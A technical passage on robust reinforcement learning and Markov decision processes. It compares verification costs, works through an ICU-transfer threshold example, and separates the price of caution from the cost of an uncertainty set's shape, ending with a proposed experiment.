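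| Share of environments in which a good policy exists | Badings and colleagues' drone, about 10,000 states | 900 parameters | One solution per sampled environment |
| Violation risk, reusing the training environments | Rickard and colleagues' drone | 200 sampled models | Almost 24 hours |
| Probability of success in a continuous system | Badings's heating problem, 82 million transitions | Uncertain model parameters | About 8 minutes |
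| Settling close to a target | Li and colleagues' cart-pole, 4 state variables | None | 21 hours |
| Never leaving a region | Li and colleagues' quadrotor, 6 state variables | None | 58 hours |

A large policy network directly hinders mainly proofs about continuous systems, where the verifier has to bound the network's output over whole regions. For finite models and sampled environments, the analyst only has to run the network. The benchmark policies of Zouitine and colleagues have two hidden layers of 256 units, or about 75,000 weights for Ant. Ant also has 27 observed quantities, far more than the six state variables in the table. The scenario bound would still apply to such a policy.

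### What caution costs a hospital or a power grid

Robust policies can be simple. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) studies whether to move hospital patients to intensive care early, given uncertainty about their transition probabilities. It proves that the best robust policy can be a threshold rule, which is easy for staff to follow.

Caution lowers the threshold for early transfer, as a simplified example shows. Suppose early transfer has a value of 0.91, allowing for the bed it takes up. Waiting is worth 0.97 if the patient stays stable and 0.50 if the patient deteriorates, so its expected value is 0.97 − 0.47p, where p is the probability of deterioration. At the estimate p = 0.10, waiting is better, at 0.923. If p could be as high as 0.15, the worst case for waiting is 0.8995, so a robust planner transfers the patient. Compared with waiting, this loses 0.013 if the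 estimate was right and gains 0.0105 if p was 0.15. The calculation treats the value of a bed as fixed, but in a crowded unit, extra early transfers could displace sicker patients, so the uncertainty set should also include demand for beds.

In control problems, the loss in performance from a guarantee can depend heavily on the controller. Donti and colleagues' stability guarantee raised the average control cost by more than half in one system, but in their simulated power grid, two controllers with the same guarantee differed ninefold in control cost under an adversary.

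### Is the loss due to caution or to the shape of the set?

This evidence could mean that a policy must give up some performance in favorable conditions to be safe in adverse ones. Alternatively, much of the loss may come from uncertainty sets that include impossible environments.

The two drone examples show that either can be right. Let θ₀ be the ordinary wind, π₀ the best policy for it, π_c the policy with the best worst case when one wind applies throughout, and π_r the policy with the best worst case when the wind may differ at each crossing. The total loss in ordinary conditions is then

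J(π₀, θ₀) − J(π_r, θ₀) = [J(π₀, θ₀) − J(π_c, θ₀)] + [J(π_c, θ₀) − J(π_r, θ₀)].

The first bracket is the price of caution and the second the cost of the set's shape. With θ₀ = 0.2 and a range of 0.1 to 0.3:

| Problem | π₀ | π_c | π_r | Price of caution | Cost of shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossings, detour at 0.55 | Short route, 0.64 | Short route, 0.64 | Detour, 0.55 | 0 | 0.09 |
| One crossing, detour at 0.75 | Short route, 0.80 | Detour, 0.75 | Detour, 0.75 | 0.05 | 0 |

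Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a ball describes the uncertainty better than a rectangular set, or box, if large errors in many states at once are unlikely. A ball fills 79% of the box around it in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. They also argue that the usual hardness proof doesn't apply to balls, and they compute the worst case by treating the ball as a union of infinitely many rectangular sets.

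However, volume exaggerates the practical difference. If small errors reduce the value by Σ gᵢxᵢ, the largest loss is β√(Σ gᵢ²) over a ball of radius β and β Σ |gᵢ| over the surrounding box. With 100 equally important errors, the largest loss over the box is ten times that over the ball. If one error matters far more than the rest, the two losses are nearly equal. But when a storm makes every crossing worse at once, the real environment lies in a corner of the box outside the ball, so a certificate based on the ball would be false.

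The benchmarks give some support to the second reading. M2TD3's opponent can change the parameters during an episode, but the tests keep them fixed. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) trains against fixed parameter values instead, and one version of its method averaged 2.04 times M2TD3's normalized worst-case score. However, the two methods differ in other ways, and the static approach performed poorly on Ant. As and colleagues note a similar problem with their safety penalty, which may keep a robot out of rewarding states that are safe in reality, just because the simulators' predictions for those states differ.

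For trained policies, a third possible cause is that training failed to find the best robust policy. Hamed and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, since wider ranges hurt performance even in conditions those ranges covered.

A useful experiment would train the same algorithm with the same parameter ranges against three opponents: one that fixes the parameters for an episode, one that can change them slowly and one that can change them freely. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) already scores policies on MuJoCo tasks under both fixed and slowly changing parameters, so much of the test setup exists. The ranges should include the reference values, and the results should include scores at those values, the average and the worst case. Repeating the comparison on a small finite model, where a computer can find the exact best policies, would show how much of the performance loss comes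 from training. If the policy trained against fixed parameters did better at the reference values and no worse in the fixed-parameter worst case, the other policies' extra loss would be due to the shape of their uncertainty sets. If the exact best policy for fixed parameters still lost as much, the loss would be due to caution, and a better-shaped set would not reduce it.
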